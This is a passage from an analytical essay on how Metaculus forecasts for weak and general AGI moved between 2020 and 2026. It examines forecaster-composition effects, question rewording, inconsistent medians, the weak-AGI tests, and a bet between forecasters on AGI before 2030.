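In 2020 the pool was far smaller, so newcomers could shift the median much more. The weak-AGI median fell from about 2050 to 2032 between January and the end of August, but nobody seems to have recorded how many people were forecasting during that time. If the number grew steadily from 20 in January 2020 to 284 in March 2022, it would have been about 95 by the end of August 2020.

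At that size, the original 20 forecasters would have held about 0.2% of the weight unless they had come back to update. If the question had only 50 forecasters by then, the original 20 would have held about 4%. On either assumption, the early 2020 and August 2020 figures describe nearly separate sets of forecasts. Some of the original 20 surely did return, since people who forecast on a new AGI question in its first weeks are likely to be regular users, but the number is unknown. New forecasters alone could have produced the whole 18-year drop.

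Even if the movement came from new forecasters, GPT-3 may still have changed people's minds. Someone who expected AGI in 2060, read the GPT-3 paper in June, decided on 2035 and then opened a Metaculus account would count as a newcomer, even though GPT-3 had changed their mind. The contributor to the August 2020 thread who would have "laughed" five months earlier at the idea of AGI that decade would also have appeared in Metaculus's records as a new user with an early date. At best, the records distinguish people who revised a forecast on the site from people who made their first one.

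The weighting could also explain some of the rise in 2021. Suppose ten excited people joined a question in the summer of 2020 and became the newest ten of 100 forecasters. They would have 43% of the weight. After 30 more people had forecast, the same ten would have 9%. If the later 30 were less excited, the median would drift back towards its old level even if nobody had changed their mind.

This account fits the lack of any named person who moved to a later date during 2021. It also fits the general-AI question, which opened in late August 2020, when interest in GPT-3 was still high, and whose forecast dates also moved later during 2021. But the two questions probably shared many forecasters, and regular users who returned and chose later dates would have produced the same curve. The account also depends on people who joined in 2021 expecting AGI later than those who joined in the summer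 of 2020. That is plausible for a quieter year, but nobody has checked it.

### Old forecasts and copied forecasts

Many people forecast once on Metaculus and never return. Their forecasts stay in the calculation, but on a busy question they have almost no effect because newer forecasts get more weight. With 284 forecasters, the newest forecast counts several million times as much as the oldest.

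When a question gets few new forecasts, old ones keep their influence for longer. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, an introduction to the platform, calls the community prediction a "time-weighted" combination, but the formula weights forecasts by their order, not by the time between them. If nobody forecasts for six months, the newest forecast is six months old and still has the greatest weight. The weak-AGI median was 2032 in both August and November 2020, which could mean that forecasters didn't change their minds or that few of them visited the question that autumn.

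Metaculus has since started to withdraw old forecasts automatically unless their owners renew them. By default, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime. For the weak-AGI question, which closes on 1 January 2200, that is 18 years, so a forecast from its first week would lapse in 2038.

Other forecasters just repeat the published figure. In the help text on an old copy of its weak-AGI question, Metaculus encouraged users to compare themselves with the community. It asked those with unusual forecasts, "might there be something you're overlooking that others have seen?", but allowed that they might have special insight. The advice is sensible for an individual, because the community prediction is usually better than one person's guess. Copying can also earn a good score. Christian Williams, who worked at Metaculus, agreed that a user who always copied the community prediction would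 get a high Baseline score, one of the measures that Metaculus adopted after 2020 in place of its old points.

Copying the median is bad for the group's forecast, as a user of the Effective Altruism Forum complained after seeing many people do it on some questions. It gives informed disagreement less weight and makes a figure look better supported than it is.

Copying the current median can also make a temporary composition effect last. In the example of nine forecasters and four newcomers with a median of 2040, if six more people join and copy that date and the four newcomers then leave, the remaining 15 still have a median of 2040, although none of the original nine has changed their forecast. Without the six copiers, the median would have returned to 2050.

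Some of the 70 newcomers in April 2022 may also have copied the community prediction. If so, they added to the count without moving the median, and the movement must have come from the other newcomers or from returning forecasters. The median rose by 15 years in the year after its 2020 low, so copying evidently did not hold it there, but it may have slowed the rise.

### The records that would settle it

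Metaculus must hold every user's forecasts to calculate scores, but it does not appear to have released the individual forecasts on either AGI question. Outsiders have usually worked with the history of the community prediction. One forum author studied 557 Metaculus questions and described the data as 45,000 predictions. A commenter pointed out that these were values of the community prediction over time, at most 101 for each question.

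The analysis that removed each user in turn used individual forecasts on yes-or-no questions. So did *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, which used Metaculus data to test whether a few accomplished forecasters chosen from a larger pool could do better than the community prediction. These methods are simple, so the obstacle is access to the data on the AGI questions.

An analyst would need every forecast from January 2020 to December 2021, with its time, its full probability distribution and an anonymous code for the user. The analyst would first find everyone who forecast before the GPT-3 paper came out on 28 May 2020 and again between then and the end of August. The change in their predicted dates would show how much returning forecasters moved.

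The second step would be to recompute the community prediction twice. The first version would keep existing forecasters at their May forecasts and add the newcomers. The second would leave out the newcomers and include only the existing forecasters' revisions. If the first version fell to about 2032 and the second stayed near 2050, the drop would have come from new forecasters. The opposite result would mean existing forecasters changed their minds.

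Both versions could fall, and the two drops would not add up to the total, because medians do not add. Probabilities by a fixed year do. Call the newcomers' share of the weight *s*. Then the change in the published chance of AGI by, say, 2036 is the sum of two parts:

- (1 − *s*) × (the change in the earlier forecasters' average chance)
- *s* × (the newcomers' average chance minus the earlier forecasters' old average)

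The averages use the site's weights, and the split is exact if the relative weights among the earlier forecasters stay the same. As an invented example, suppose the published chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 40% to 50% and newcomers held half the weight. If the earlier forecasters stayed at 40%, the newcomers must have averaged 60%. If the newcomers averaged 40%, the earlier forecasters must have risen to 60%. If both groups ended at 50%, each group contributed five percentage points to the rise. The published figure is the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires the individual forecasts.

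Forecasters have more reason to return and update if their views have changed, so looking only at those who returned would probably overstate how far the whole original group had moved. Those who did not return might have kept their views or lost interest. Metaculus now lets users "reaffirm" an unchanged forecast, which distinguishes the two cases, but few people would have used the option in 2020 even if it had existed. An analyst could still set limits on the group's shift by assuming, first, that everyone who did not return kept their old date, and then that they all moved as much as those who did return.

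An easier partial test may be possible without the individual data. Metaculus used to calculate a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users based partly on their track records. It stopped in November 2024 but says the site still shows the figure's history. If that history covers the weak-AGI question, and the Metaculus Prediction fell much less in 2020 than the community prediction, people without a track record probably caused a good part of the community prediction's fall. If the two figures fell together, the cause would be less clear, because experienced users might have moved their dates or joined the question for the first time.

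### Studies that follow the same people

Forecasters can avoid the problem by asking the same people again. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, did this informally in 2026 with a chart of named individuals, which it also posted on LessWrong. Its author made the chart because a change in a combined forecast might come entirely from a change in who is forecasting. It included only people who had made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty, using broadly similar definitions of AGI.

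According to FutureSearch, most of these people moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, most of those who changed their dates moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, including the chart's author.

In 2025, the Metaculus community's forecast also moved to a later date, as did those of many named people. A change in who was forecasting is therefore a less likely explanation for that shift than for the one in 2021, when the named people and the Metaculus medians moved in different directions. But the chart shows the Metaculus community as a single line among the individuals, and a change in who was forecasting could still have affected that line.

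The chart has other weaknesses. The author rounded the forecasts to four dates, was generous about what counted as the same definition, and had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges. The chart also leaves out anyone who forecast only once, so it is biased towards people who change their minds, as are the individual statements from 2020 and 2021.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, runs a more formal version called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes LEAP as a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. In its eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, members expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

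The organisers of a panel decide whom to ask, so a burst of publicity cannot bring in hundreds of enthusiasts. That removes the most serious problem with Metaculus. But a monthly panel rarely stays fixed, because some members skip rounds, others drop out, and organisers may recruit replacements. A comparison between two rounds avoids the composition effect only if it is limited to people who answered both, and even then the people who stay may differ from those who leave. A panel surveyed in early 2020 and again that autumn would have shown directly whether GPT-3 changed its members' dates, but LEAP began too late to do this.

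AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers both before and after GPT-3, in 2016 and 2022. The second round used the same questions, wording and definition of an expert, which was a researcher who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, 21% of those invited replied in 2016 and 17% in 2022. Only 45 of the 740 people who answered in 2022, about 6%, had also answered in 2016.

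The survey therefore compares almost entirely different people. It is still less exposed to the composition effect than Metaculus, because the researchers qualified through their publications and could not sign up after reading exciting news. The median wait for high-level machine intelligence was about eight years shorter in 2022 than in 2016, but the median date moved only about two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059. Even that small change could have come from many new researchers with different expectations entering the field.

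The 45 repeat respondents each made one forecast before GPT-3 and one after it. Comparing the two would remove the effect of newcomers, but it could not show in which of the six years anyone's view had changed. In a group that small, a few people who changed their dates for unusual reasons could also move the median by several years.

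## What else can move a published forecast when nobody's view of AI has changed?

People can change their forecasts without changing their opinions if the question's wording changes or they start to read it differently. Metaculus reworded its weak-AGI question, and its users had trouble from the beginning understanding what the published date meant.

### The new title

An old copy of the Metaculus page has the original wording. The later wording appears in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), which is dated to when the question opened but is a repost from March 2023.

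| | Original | By March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Event in the title | The first "Artificial General Intelligence system" | The first "weakly general AI system" |
| Term that the four tests define | "An artificial general intelligence" | "AI system" |
| Note on difficulty | AGI is hard to define, and these tests set an "arguably somewhat lower bar" than another question | None |
| The four tests and the rules for settling the question | | Unchanged |

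The warning about the lower bar had been in the body text, where a hurried reader could miss it. Metaculus removed it and put "weakly" in the title. The change affected what people thought they were forecasting, but not what would count as a correct answer.

The date of the change is uncertain. On 29 January 2021 a forum commenter quoted the text with the old definition, and Astral Codex Ten still wrote of the "first AGI" on 8 February. By January 2023 another website was showing the new Metaculus title. The titles of related questions do not narrow this down. A related question that opened on 5 May 2020 refers to "weak AGI", although the main question still had its old title then, so either Metaculus later edited the related question's title or users had the nickname before the official change.

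Before the change, even people who followed the subject took the forecast to be about something broader than its criteria described. On 8 October 2020, two readers discussed this in the comments on Linch's *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (2020), a post by an active forecaster. matthew.vandermerwe warned that the criteria were quite different from any standard meaning of AGI and that nobody knew how many forecasters had read them. jacobpfau suspected that most Metaculus users were used to checking how a question's criteria differed from its intent.

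An exchange a few months later suggests that the warning was needed. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum (Cotra, 2021), a reader told Cotra that the Metaculus median for "fully general AI" was 2035 and asked why her own date was so much later. Linch pointed out that the Metaculus question used a weaker definition, and the reader admitted not having read it carefully. Linch replied that others had made the same mistake with this question, and that Metaculus and forecasters in general should do more to make headlines match the criteria.

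Cotra thought 2035 a reasonable median for the event Metaculus had defined, and said her own best guess might be even sooner. Her median for transformative AI, which she had just given in a podcast, was 2055. One person with one set of beliefs about AI therefore had two dates at least 20 years apart, depending on the event. (The 2055 is a few years later than the date in her 2020 report. It is the only hint that any of the eight forecasters followed earlier was moving later at the time, and the difference is small enough to be the day-to-day variation she described.)

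Her numbers give an idea of how much misreading the question could matter. She put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 12 to 15%, and her answer on the Metaculus tests implies a chance of about 50% by the same year. Suppose everyone on Metaculus agreed with her. If they all answered the question as written, the published chance would be about 50%. If a quarter of them forecast transformative AI instead, it would be about 41%, and if half did, about 32%. The last case would cut the odds by slightly more than half, a change similar in size to the whole drift of 2021.

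A growing share of users who had read only the headline could therefore have moved the median later in 2021 without anyone changing their opinion of AI. Blogs had begun to quote the figure as a date for AGI, which may have attracted such users. But nobody measured how many users misread the question in either year, so this is only a possibility.

The new title would have had the opposite effect, because someone asked about a "weakly general" system is less likely to imagine a machine that can do every job, and so more likely to give an early date. The change cannot explain why the median rose to 2047 by October 2021. If Metaculus changed the title in late 2021 or 2022, that could have contributed to the fall that followed. The effect would have been gradual, as forecasts made under the old title lost their weight.

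The new title helped some readers more than others. In April 2022, Leong's post about the six-year drop called the figure the "Metaculus AGI Prediction", though the title may not have changed by then. A year later, the LessWrong post that plotted the general-AI question distinguished "weak AGI" from "AGI" in its title.

### When a date is about tests

Even if forecasters read the criteria carefully, a system could pass all four tests without having the ability they stand for, because the tests are short tasks. It could converse for a while, resolve pronouns, sit a mathematics exam and play a video game, yet be unable to keep a project going for a month, as most office jobs require. Ryan Carey remarked in April 2022 that the tests were nearly solved, but that did not mean the automation of human work was equally near.

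Cotra gave a reason to expect such gaps. She guessed that researchers choose benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, to be hard but feasible for current models, then write harder ones once models do very well on them, and that this may happen several times before anything transformative arrives. If so, any list of tests that looked demanding in January 2020 was likely to look easy within a few years, and the forecast date for passing it would move earlier more quickly than the date for AGI in the broad sense.

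A single test can also delay the forecast date. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, wrote in his working notes some time after GPT-4 came out that a specially trained version of that model could probably pass the first three weak-AGI tests. The remaining test was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the model was too slow to play in real time, though he thought a dedicated machine might solve this. For jacobpfau, the game was the important criterion, and without it the question would have been "far from AGI". Someone who agreed with both of them would mainly have been forecasting when an AI could learn that game.

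The date also depends on whether anyone bothers to meet the question's rules. The mathematics test allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but developers train language models on huge quantities of web text and have little commercial reason to remove old exams from it. A forecaster might think AI could pass the tests by 2028 and still answer 2035, to allow time for someone to do it under the rules.

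Forecasts on the question could therefore be too early or too late for AGI in the ordinary sense. Dropping the criteria would not have solved the problem. A reader of *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* thought the forecasts in the LessWrong thread meant little because "AGI" could refer to anything from a set of services that replaced most menial jobs, with a success rate above 50%, to a system that did everything any human could do at no extra cost.

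### The economic growth question

The Metaculus median for transformative economic growth jumped from 2093 to 2189 in about a week, according to readers' comments on *Reflections*. Before the jump, the forecast gave a 25% chance of such growth before 2058 and a 75% chance before 2165.

The comments are undated in the surviving copy. Somebody had linked to the post by 1 September 2020, and the comments most likely come from the following weeks. At about the same time, the weak-AGI median was 2032 and apparently steady.

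Part of the jump comes from the shape of the forecast, which had 25% of its probability spread over the 72 years from 2093 to 2165. Moving one percentage point from before the median to after it would therefore have shifted the median by about three years. In the weak-AGI forecast of February 2021, the same change would have shifted it by about one year.

The change in probability was still large. With the median at 2189, the chance of transformative growth by 2165 had fallen from 75% to less than 50% in a week, which cut the odds by more than a factor of three. Nobody in the discussion mentioned news that could explain the drop, and it is hard to think of an event in AI in late summer 2020 that would have made fast growth so much less likely.

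The most likely explanation is that few people were forecasting, so a handful who doubted that such growth would ever happen could have moved the median by themselves. Metaculus might also have edited the question that week. The commenters gave neither the number of forecasters nor the question's edit history, so it is impossible to tell whether either happened.

This forecast moved even though it had a clear definition. Economic growth is much easier to measure than AGI, which is why one participant in the August thread preferred to forecast it.

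### Three forecasts that do not fit together

On 30 December 2021, the Metaculus user casens asked how long it would take to get from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than humans. The question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), made it possible to check the two AGI forecasts against each other.

A superintelligent system should be able to do whatever the general-AI question requires. General AI should therefore arrive no later than superintelligence, and the wait from weak AGI to general AI should be no longer than the wait from weak AGI to superintelligence. In spring 2023 a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* noticed that the forecasts broke this rule. When someone answered that the questions had different criteria, the commenter replied that the criteria still implied the rule.

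The three forecasts were still inconsistent in late October 2025, when a Metaculus page showed their medians together. An undated Metaculus page shows the medians earlier, when the weak-AGI question had 1,523 forecasters instead of about 1,700.

| | Earlier page | Late October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median for weak AGI | 21 October 2027 | 17 October 2027 |
| Median for general AI | 31 July 2032 | June 2033 |
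| Gap between those medians | 57 months | About 68 months |
| Median wait from weak AGI to superintelligence | 42.2 months | 32.8 months |

Adding 32.8 months to October 2027 gives July 2030. Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that Metaculus users expected superintelligence about three years before the first AI that could pass a set of exams and assemble a model car.

This subtraction overstates the conflict, because the median of the total wait can be well beyond the sum of the two medians. Both waits have a long tail of late outcomes, and a long delay in either one is enough to make the total late. The October 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance that superintelligence would follow weak AGI within about nine months, and a 25% chance that it would take more than 135 months. The earlier page gave a 25% chance of weak AGI by December 2025 and a 75% chance by March 2032.

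If we fit smooth curves to those figures and treat the two waits as independent, the median date for superintelligence falls in 2033, roughly five and a half years after the median for weak AGI. That is almost exactly where the median for general AI was, so the forecasts no longer flatly contradict each other, but they leave practically no time between general AI and superintelligence. If early weak AGI tends to be followed by fast progress, the total moves back towards the simple sum and the contradiction returns. Most people who expect AGI soon probably think the two waits are related in this way.

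The "difference in criteria" reply may also be partly right. The general-AI question requires a robot to assemble a model car, and a superintelligence that existed only as software might not have a suitable robot for a while. The comparison works even less well with an older question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), which is about a superintelligent "oracle". An oracle only has to answer questions, so it could easily come before an AI that can assemble a model car.

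The remaining mismatch reflects how people made these forecasts. Only 332 users had forecast the wait to superintelligence, fewer than a fifth as many as on either AGI question, so three different groups were probably answering. Metaculus scores each question separately, so users gain nothing by making their answers agree. Checking that they agree would mean combining two skewed distributions, which hardly anyone will do for an unpaid forecast that may not resolve for years. The superintelligence question opened two days before the end of 2021, so we can't use it to test the forecasts of 2020 and 2021 directly. But the users and software were largely the same, so the earlier forecasts were probably not much more consistent.

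### Little reward for care

A forecaster who predicts next month's inflation soon learns how good the prediction was. On the AGI questions in 2020, the typical forecaster expected to wait at least 12 years to find out. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists this among the field's problems because long waits make it much harder to give people an incentive to predict well and delay finding out whose view of the world was right.

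Metaculus gave users little incentive to forecast AGI carefully. According to its old help text, a user's total points reflected all their predictions over the life of the question. If the weak-AGI question had resolved in 2032, as the median then suggested, a careless forecast that stood for six months would have covered about 4% of the question's life. Even a user who cared a great deal about points had better uses for their time than working out an AGI timeline.

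Nobody knew whether forecasting so far ahead worked. When the subject came up in *I'm Linch Zhang, an amateur COVID-19 forecaster and generalist EA. AMA* (Zhang, 2020), Zhang declined to answer. Another participant, Stephen Clare, thought this was reasonable because "We don't know and it seems really hard to find out". The one encouraging sign was an analysis jacobpfau had seen, in which Metaculus forecasts did not get worse as the time between a question's closing and its resolution grew. However, Metaculus had been open to the public for only about five years by then, so the analysis could not have included a question with a 12-year wait, let alone a 30-year one.

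Bets on near-term events would give quicker feedback, and Cotra suggested using them to examine long-term disagreements. She added that this is harder than it sounds because people fear "losing on a technicality", meaning they could be right about the big picture but wrong about how it translates into a particular short-term result. Forecasters can be wrong about the weak-AGI tests in the same way.

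Despite these objections, a forecast can serve as a record of opinion even if it is inaccurate, and we have to measure opinion to find out whether GPT-3 changed anyone's mind. Linch compared the value of forecasting to what the philosopher Derek Parfit said about imaginary cases, which we can use to discover "not what the truth is, but what we believe". There is also some support for the level of the Metaculus median, which Cotra found reasonable for the event as defined.

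The direction in which a forecast moves may be more reliable than the date it gives. If a third of users always misread the question, the published date is wrong, but a change from one year to the next still reflects a change in opinion. The same is true if users never reconcile their answers or put little effort into them, as long as they are careless in the same way each time. This is a strong reason to trust the large drop in 2022, which appeared on both AGI questions. The argument is weaker for 2020 and 2021, because the errors probably changed. Many new forecasters joined, blogs began to quote the date, and Metaculus changed the question's title at an unknown time.

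In October 2020 jacobpfau proposed that Metaculus users choose a reason whenever they updated a forecast, such as a new calculation, a move to the median or the release of new information. The list would also have needed a category for users who had just noticed a detail in the question's terms.

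## How have the forecasts of 2020 and 2021 fared?

Neither Metaculus question had resolved by late October 2026, so it is too early to score the forecasts of 2020 and 2021. The latest medians are closer to the earlier dates forecast in those years than to the later ones. On 26 October 2026 the Metaculus median was 3 September 2027 for the weak-AGI question and 8 November 2030 for the general-AI question. The weak-AGI date is about five years before the earliest median of 2020 (2032) and about 20 years before the latest median of October 2021 (2047).

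### The medians since 2023

| Date of reading | Weak-AGI median | 25% and 75% dates | Months until the median | General-AI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | | About 32 | 2031 | The Decoder |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026, June 2030 | 20 | | Metaculus |
| 4 November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | | 24 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026, March 2032 | 24 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
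| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | | 25 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026, November 2029 | 10 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

In spring 2023, the median forecast for weak AGI was January 2026, but no system had met the criteria by then. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from mid-2023, quoted a 25% chance by July 2024, and that date also passed without one. The median date moved later by 16 months in the 11 months to July 2026. Some movement is normal when an event hasn't happened, because forecasters have to move probability from dates that have passed to later ones.

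Between July and October 2026, the weak-AGI median moved a year earlier and the general-AI median almost two years earlier. Both may have moved again since. On 18 November 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people had moved their dates earlier after a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The blogger agreed with the direction but worried that some of them were overreacting.

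The 25% date in the October reading, 23 September 2026, was a month in the past, so Metaculus users were giving more than a 25% chance that a qualifying system already existed. That belief is coherent because the question resolves to the date when the system and its abilities became public, which could be well before anyone confirms that it meets the criteria. Some of that probability may also come from users who had not updated their forecasts.

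### What a newer forecast can tell us about an older one

An answer before about mid-2039 would be closer to the 2020 low of 2032 than to the 2021 high of 2047. The October 2026 forecast gives a 75% chance of an answer before November 2029, and there must be some further chance of one between then and 2039, so it implies a more than 75% chance that the 2020 low will be closer.

The forecasters of 2026 know what happened in the six years after 2020, which makes their opinion good evidence. But they are still forecasting, on the same site and with the same criteria as the forecasters of 2020, and many may misread the question in the same way. Their median can also move by a year in three months, which makes it an unreliable standard for judging the earlier forecasts.

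Even if the 2026 forecast is right, the older forecasts may still have been reasonable. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, events given a 75% chance happen three times in four. So an event that starts at 50% can later reach 75% in at most two cases out of three (0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67). In August 2020 the median forecast gave weak AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, so a later rise above 75% was always quite likely.

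The forecast of February 2021 gave roughly a 28% chance of weak AGI by November 2029, if its probability for 2029 to 2035 is spread evenly. That chance is now 75%, and sound forecasts would rise that much at most 37% of the time. By this measure, the forecasters of early 2021 expected weak AGI somewhat too late, but the size of their error isn't very surprising. The same calculation isn't possible for October 2021, because only the median is known. That median was 11 years later than February's, so the chance by 2029 was presumably lower and the rise since then more surprising.

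### Which of the four tests has AI passed?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, posted that AI had reportedly met three of the four weak-AGI criteria, leaving only the Atari game. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

**Winograd schemas.** The question requires a score of at least 90% on a robust set. GPT-3 scored between 88% and 90% on the original set in OpenAI's paper, but much lower on a larger and harder version, so it is generous to say that it passed. Later models are stronger, and nobody discussing the remaining requirements treats resolving pronouns as the obstacle.

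The SAT mathematics criterion requires a 75th-percentile score, which was 600 in 2016, from images of the exam pages. There is no longer serious doubt that AI systems can do this. The remaining difficulty is showing that a developer kept to the limit on SAT exams in the training data.

**The Turing test.** *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* called this the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. In each of the four rounds of the 2018 finals, four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges. A judge can look for a weak point and keep pressing on it. A program can also give itself away by knowing too much, such as by stating the exact population of Norway.

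A program that no judge could distinguish from a person would still sometimes fail the silver standard. If all four judges had to guess, the program would fool fewer than two of them in 5 contests out of 16, or 31%. The weak-AGI question requires a system to pass "reliably", which cannot mean winning every contest.

Nobody can settle the matter by entering the Loebner Prize contest, because the organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and later ended it. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), opened in September 2021 and drew five forecasters, whose median forecast was July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous about a month later.

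Metaculus administrators have said that they read the criterion as "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". Blockchain.News described the test that GPT-4.5 passed as "weak", so that test may well not meet the criterion. In October 2025, months after GPT-4.5 came out, users still gave a median of May 2029 for a long, informed and adversarial Turing test. That test sounds harder than the Loebner one, so its date can't simply replace the date for this criterion.

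Mollick counted *Montezuma's Revenge* as the only test left. jacobpfau had also singled it out in 2020, whereas the 2023 post expected the Turing test to cause the delay. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum would not have been surprised if AI could already pass the *Montezuma's Revenge* test. The obstacle may be that no large developer has a reason to try.

Mollick's three passes came from three different models, but the question requires a single system to pass all four tests. A new model usually keeps the abilities of older ones, so requiring a single system may add little difficulty. Still, someone has to run all four tests on one system and publish the results.

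### How have other Metaculus AI questions turned out?

Many shorter-term questions have answers, so we can check the forecasters of 2020 and 2021 against them. A volunteer researcher collected data on all 259 AI questions on Metaculus, probably in mid-2021. For each question, the researcher used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through its lifetime, before the answer could become obvious.

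Of the 41 questions that asked for a date, seven had resolved, six of them before the median forecast and five before even the 25% date. These results may overstate how badly the forecasters underestimated AI, because, as the researcher warned, early resolutions are over-represented in such a sample. For example, a question opened in 2019 with a median of 2030 could only have resolved early or not at all by 2021.

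To correct for this, the researcher looked at all 41 questions, including the open ones, and checked how likely the forecasts had said each was to resolve by then.

| Forecast chance of having resolved by then | Questions | Resolutions the forecasts implied | Actual resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |

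The implied numbers are the number of questions in each row multiplied by the low and high ends of the row's range. In the last three rows, the forecasts implied at least 5.75 resolutions, but only four happened. The apparent underestimate disappears, and if anything the forecasters look slightly too optimistic about speed. But the sample is tiny, and one of the questions in the last row arguably should have resolved already.

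The results of the yes-or-no questions also suggest that forecasters expected too much progress. Forty-one of these questions asked whether some development would happen by a deadline. The median forecasts implied about 17.5 successes, and 11 happened. If the forecasts were accurate and the questions independent, there would be only a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer successes. The questions were not independent, because one slow year for AI affects many of them at once, so the shortfall is weaker evidence than the 2.5% figure implies. They all ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days, so they are a weak guide to forecasts that look decades ahead.

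On 16 questions about quantities, forecasters erred equally often in each direction. Their main fault on these questions was overconfidence, because only two answers fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their forecasts, where about eight should have.

Some forecasts failed for reasons unrelated to what AI could do. In some cases nobody had tried the task, and in others a team had met the technical standard but had not submitted the work to a journal, which the question required. Both problems could also delay the resolution of the weak-AGI question. Metaculus can also be slow to resolve questions. The person who wrote many of the site's AI questions told the researcher that he would deal with up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but 18 months later he had not done so.

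More recent forecasts have erred in the other direction. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, nearly everyone expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. People with strong forecasting records and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd said his own March 2025 forecasts were also too slow. Metaculus users may therefore have expected AI to progress a little too fast around 2021, and forecasters in general may have expected it to progress too slowly by 2025.

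### The forecasts of August 2020

Some forecasts in the August 2020 thread are specific enough to compare with events. The contributor who expected a GPT-5 a thousand times larger than GPT-3 within three years was two years too early. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has not published its size. Perez expected a model with human-level language ability between early 2022 and early 2025. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so if its Turing test result counts as human-level language ability, the forecast was right by a few weeks at most.

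Kokotajlo gave AGI a 39% chance of arriving before 2030, while Martin gave it 5%. The October 2026 forecast for the general-AI question gives a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 50% chance by November 2030. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates gives about 42% before 2030, close to Kokotajlo's figure. The criteria differ, but by this standard Kokotajlo's forecast was much better than Martin's.

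The agreement is partly luck, because Kokotajlo expected AGI sooner than the Metaculus users of 2026 do. A later comment in the thread, evidently his, praised his forecast of "33% by 2026". If that figure comes from the same curve, only six percentage points were left for the years up to 2030. Once the years that have passed are ruled out, the curve implies a 6 / 67, or about 9%, chance of AGI before 2030. His curve was therefore right about the chance for the decade but put most of it in years when AGI did not arrive. He has since revised his dates several times.

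### The bet at 78 to 22

A user suggested that Kokotajlo and Martin bet on their disagreement. The user averaged their probabilities to get 22% and set the stakes to match. Martin would pay $78 if AGI arrived before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it did not. Each would expect to gain $17 by his own probabilities:

- Kokotajlo: 0.39 × $78 − 0.61 × $22 = $17
- Martin: 0.95 × $22 − 0.05 × $78 = $17

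Martin accepted. Kokotajlo had already objected that if he won, he would either not be around to collect or have much less need for money. He saw the bet as a 61% chance of paying $22 and a 39% chance of getting nothing. He never agreed to it in the thread, so the bet was almost certainly never made.

His objection makes it hard to infer a probability from the odds he would accept. The table shows the minimum Martin would have to stake against Kokotajlo's $22, depending on what a dollar would be worth to Kokotajlo after AGI.

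| Worth of a dollar after AGI | Least that Martin must stake | Chance of AGI that those odds suggest |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $34 | 39% |
| $0.44 | $78 | 22% |
| $0.10 | $344 | 6% |
| Nothing | No amount is enough | None |

Kokotajlo puts the chance of AGI at 39% in every row, but an observer who saw him insist that Martin stake $344 against his $22 would conclude that he put it at 6%. Martin, who put the chance at 5%, could justify staking up to $418, so a deal was possible unless a dollar after AGI was worth less than about eight cents to Kokotajlo. Martin's odds can mislead in the same way. He joked that if he lost, he would be "far too excited/terrified/dead to worry", so losing a large stake might not have troubled him.

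Kokotajlo did make another bet on the subject, apparently the one he described as 10 to 1, with stakes of $1,000 and $100. Jonas Vollmer agreed to lend him his possible winnings in advance so that he could spend the money while it was still useful. Kokotajlo would repay the loan with interest in 2030 unless he won, in which case his opponent would repay it. He accepted the deal as "better than nothing", but pointed out that he would escape repayment only in a world where he no longer cared about money, so the deal amounted to an expensive loan and an ordinary long-term one would have been better.
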